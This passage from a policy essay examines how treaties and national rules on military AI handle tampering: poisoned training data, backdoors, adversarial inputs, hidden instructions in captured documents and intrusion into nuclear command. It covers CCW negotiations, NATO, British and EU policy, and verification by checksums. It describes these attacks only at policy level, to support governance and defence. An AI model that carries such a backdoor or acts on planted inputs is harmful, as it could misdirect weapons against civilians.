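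| States should prevent unintended bias, including in datasets | Engineers would have to examine the data | Poisoned data, where the bias is intended |
| States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | It covers retraining and updates | Changes that an intruder makes in secret |

By the summer the draft also required states to ensure that these weapons were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for the group to keep that paragraph. It was the closest the draft came to a security rule, because nobody can predict how a weapon will behave if an outsider can alter it.

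한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, describes how the paragraph disappeared. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham proposed defining it as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Investigators in the convoy case would need those records. Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic for a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it to be absolute. The chair tried to save the paragraph by explaining what each term required, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

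The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, contains none of the four terms. 한겨레21 found that the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and the review of changes that affect targeting had also been dropped. Israel had argued that IHL requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, not advance knowledge of everything a weapon will do. That objection is weak, because the clause added nothing to what IHL already requires. The United States called the clause redundant, but a redundant clause can be ignored and need not be deleted.

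The article also lists the clause on mission parameters among the deletions. A version of it may have survived, however, because Türkiye was still explaining to the group how it interpreted a paragraph on that subject hours before the report was adopted. The chair later summarised the report for the member states in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects, but did not mention hacking.

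The report also describes the weapons it covers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that this description includes any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can find and engage a target. Read literally, it could cover separate sensors and data-processing software, which would make them subject to weapons reviews. That would be good for security, since an adversary may find it easier to corrupt a data feed than a missile. But the description is limited to systems that engage targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so it excludes a tool like Maven, where a person approves the strike.

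### The review conference

In November 2026 the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the effort. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law governs these weapons.

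*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still directed the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference had been removed.

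The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument by consensus, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The mandate does not rule out a clause on tampering. The simplest way to get one would be to copy the 2019 wording, which every major military power has already accepted. That might still fail, because states removed the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects in the final week, even though it had long been in the draft.

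### Texts on military AI in general

The CCW texts deal only with autonomous weapons. Other agreements cover military AI more broadly, including software that helps commanders choose targets. The main ones, none of which is legally binding, are a General Assembly resolution, a declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and the outcomes of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started the same year.

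| Text | What it asks for on security | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly Resolution 79/239 (2024) | No specific duty; it affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life | 159 states voted for it | Russia and North Korea voted against; five states abstained |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Rigorous testing of safety and security throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain and France | China, Russia, India and Iran |
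| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul (2024) | Measures to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing military AI | About 60 states, including the United States | China; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| REAIM outcome, A Coruña (2026) | Risk assessments, robust testing and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

The Political Declaration contains the most useful security language. A military that followed it would test for security as well as accuracy, and keep testing after the system entered service. It would also document its data sources so that its own staff could audit them, which would help them trace poisoned images. The word "appropriate" before "rigorous testing" weakens the declaration because it leaves each state to judge its own efforts. Nobody checks whether the states that endorsed the declaration follow it.

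American support has since weakened. The United States endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 but refused to sign the A Coruña text, a month after the Pentagon's strategy memorandum prioritized speed. In late 2025 the General Assembly followed Resolution 79/239 with a second resolution on the same subject, which scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for 2026.

An older text on general cyber security is more specific about backdoors. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly, acting without a vote, called on all states to be guided by the group's report. This norm is voluntary, applies in peacetime and does not mention AI, but a backdoor in a model is plainly a harmful hidden function. Unlike the texts on military AI, it addresses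 both states that might plant a backdoor and states that have to defend against one.

### NATO and Britain

NATO's 2021 AI strategy warns that hostile states and other groups will probably try to exploit defects in the allies' AI, and says the allies must strive to protect it from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". It also calls for security certification, with audits that stress-test AI systems. The 2024 revision adds plans for testing AI across the alliance.

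This describes the problem much better than the UN texts do, but the strategy is a political commitment, and each ally buys and tests most of its own weapons. If one ally's poorly tested model contributes to a shared picture of the battlefield, its mistakes affect the other allies too. NATO therefore has a stronger practical reason than the UN to set a common standard.

Britain relies on internal orders to secure its military AI. Its 2022 policy on defence AI requires systems to be reliable and secure, and a directive from November 2024, JSP 936, sets out how the Ministry of Defence should apply it. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must manage risks from design to disposal.

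The British directive therefore gives investigators someone to question after a failure, which the NATO strategy does not. Staff must follow the British directive, but the ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament, and a foreign civilian injured by a manipulated British weapon could not sue based on it alone. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has the same limits.

### What the EU leaves out

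Unlike the military texts, Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It specifically mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples, the usual name for adversarial inputs. These requirements are being phased in.

But the act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Software that detects people at a border may therefore have to meet Article 15, while the same software in a gun turret does not, even though tampering with the turret is far more dangerous.

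Despite the exclusion, a company that sells one model to both hospitals and armies must still comply with the act for the civilian product, and the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect them against intruders. An army that buys such a model gets some benefit from these requirements, but loses it when the supplier retrains the model on military data solely for the army's use. Retraining is also one of the points at which an adversary could poison the model.

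Member states can fill the gap through their own laws and contracts. The Council of Europe's binding 2024 convention on AI will not help them, because it also excludes national defence.

### Whether existing law is enough

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control of its weapons. There are reasonable arguments for this view. States already have to verify targets, and no armed force wants a weapon that an enemy can turn against it. Technical rules also go out of date. The 2019 principles, for example, mention spoofing, but their drafters did not foresee instructions hidden in a captured document.

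CCDCOE's lawyers think existing law includes a duty to keep intruders out, but they could not find a state that had explicitly said so. Governments that consider existing law sufficient could remove much of the doubt, without a treaty, by declaring that they interpret it this way. Their willingness to do so would show whether they think the law already contains the duty or simply do not want one.

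### A treaty duty to resist tampering

A treaty could require states to test weapons against deliberate deception, record every change to a model, and suspend a system when a serious flaw appears. Deployers could do all of this with current technology. A treaty could not require weapons to be impossible to manipulate, because nobody can certify a large neural network against every input.

So far, even supporters of a treaty have given manipulation little attention. In August the ICRC proposed two additions to the experts' draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Both would reduce the harm from some manipulations, because a weapon that never fires at people is harder to manipulate into attacking a market. But neither would protect a bus that the software misidentifies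 as a rocket launcher, because rocket launchers are military by nature and would still be permitted targets.

The larger objection is that a treaty may not bind the states that matter most. Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, so that Russia and the United States cannot veto them. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came about that way. It greatly reduced the trade in mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several countries that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave. A similar treaty on AI could set a standard for suppliers that sell to many armies, but its members might still face enemies that had accepted no limits.

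### Sharing incidents and protecting nuclear command

Less ambitious proposals start with sharing information. In 2021 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set rules for encounters between the two countries' ships. Existing texts are much more limited. Under the December 2025 draft, states would be asked to investigate possible violations internally. The states that signed in A Coruña agreed to share information about their national oversight, where security allows.

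Reporting a successful manipulation could show adversaries what works, so a state could leave out the details and report only the type of failure, or a flaw in software that many countries use. It could also privately warn a neutral neighbour that a diverted weapon is heading its way. Ukraine's foreign minister gave a public explanation only after Ukrainian drones had hit a Latvian fuel depot. Since 2024 a UN directory has listed official contacts for serious cyber incidents, and states could also use it for incidents involving AI.

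Limits on manipulation would matter most for nuclear command, which includes the satellites, radars and networks that warn of attack and carry orders to forces. A state that finds an intruder there cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its weapons, and might feel pressure to use them while it still can. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the major powers agree to stay out of one another's nuclear command systems.

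Governments have so far promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, rather than to secure military AI against attack. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and Russia among those against. Human control is a valuable safeguard, but it does not protect leaders from a false warning. If an adversary manipulates the software that searches satellite images for missile launches, a human may make the final decision in response to an attack that is not happening.

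The main difficulty with Danzig's proposal is that the same satellites and networks often serve conventional forces, so a military that expects to fight a conventional war would be reluctant to leave them alone. The United States would also have to give up, or make an exception for, cyber operations like those it reportedly aimed at North Korean missiles.

### Verification

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a missile's software has a backdoor. Even if they examine the AI model, its owner can replace it as soon as they leave. A thorough inspection would also give them the weights and training data that an adversary needs to design a manipulation. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Many armed forces would take the same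 position.

When a model passes its review, the state could deposit the model's checksum with an outside body. After a disputed strike, investigators could compare it with the checksum of the model used. This would show whether the model had changed since the review, without the state having to disclose it in advance, but the state would still have to give investigators the file it had actually used.

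A duty on states to secure their own weapons may not need much verification. Unlike cheating on a ban, which gives a state an advantage, neglecting its own security mainly helps its enemies. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either. States have less incentive to fix a weakness when the victims are foreign civilians and the repair would take a useful weapon out of service, so they would still have reason to publish their test procedures and let allies observe the tests.

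A promise not to manipulate someone else's systems is different, because the temptation is to break it secretly. The potential victim, however, can search its own networks without asking anyone's permission. Suppose a state keeps ten hidden programs in a rival's nuclear command system, and each has a 20% chance of discovery. If those chances are independent, the probability that the rival finds at least one is

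$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 89\%$$

One careful intrusion would still have a good chance of going unnoticed. If the rival did notice it, it would have to work out who was responsible, and a third country might have planted the program to start a quarrel. An agreement would therefore need a private channel through which one government can ask another about an intrusion before either acts on it.
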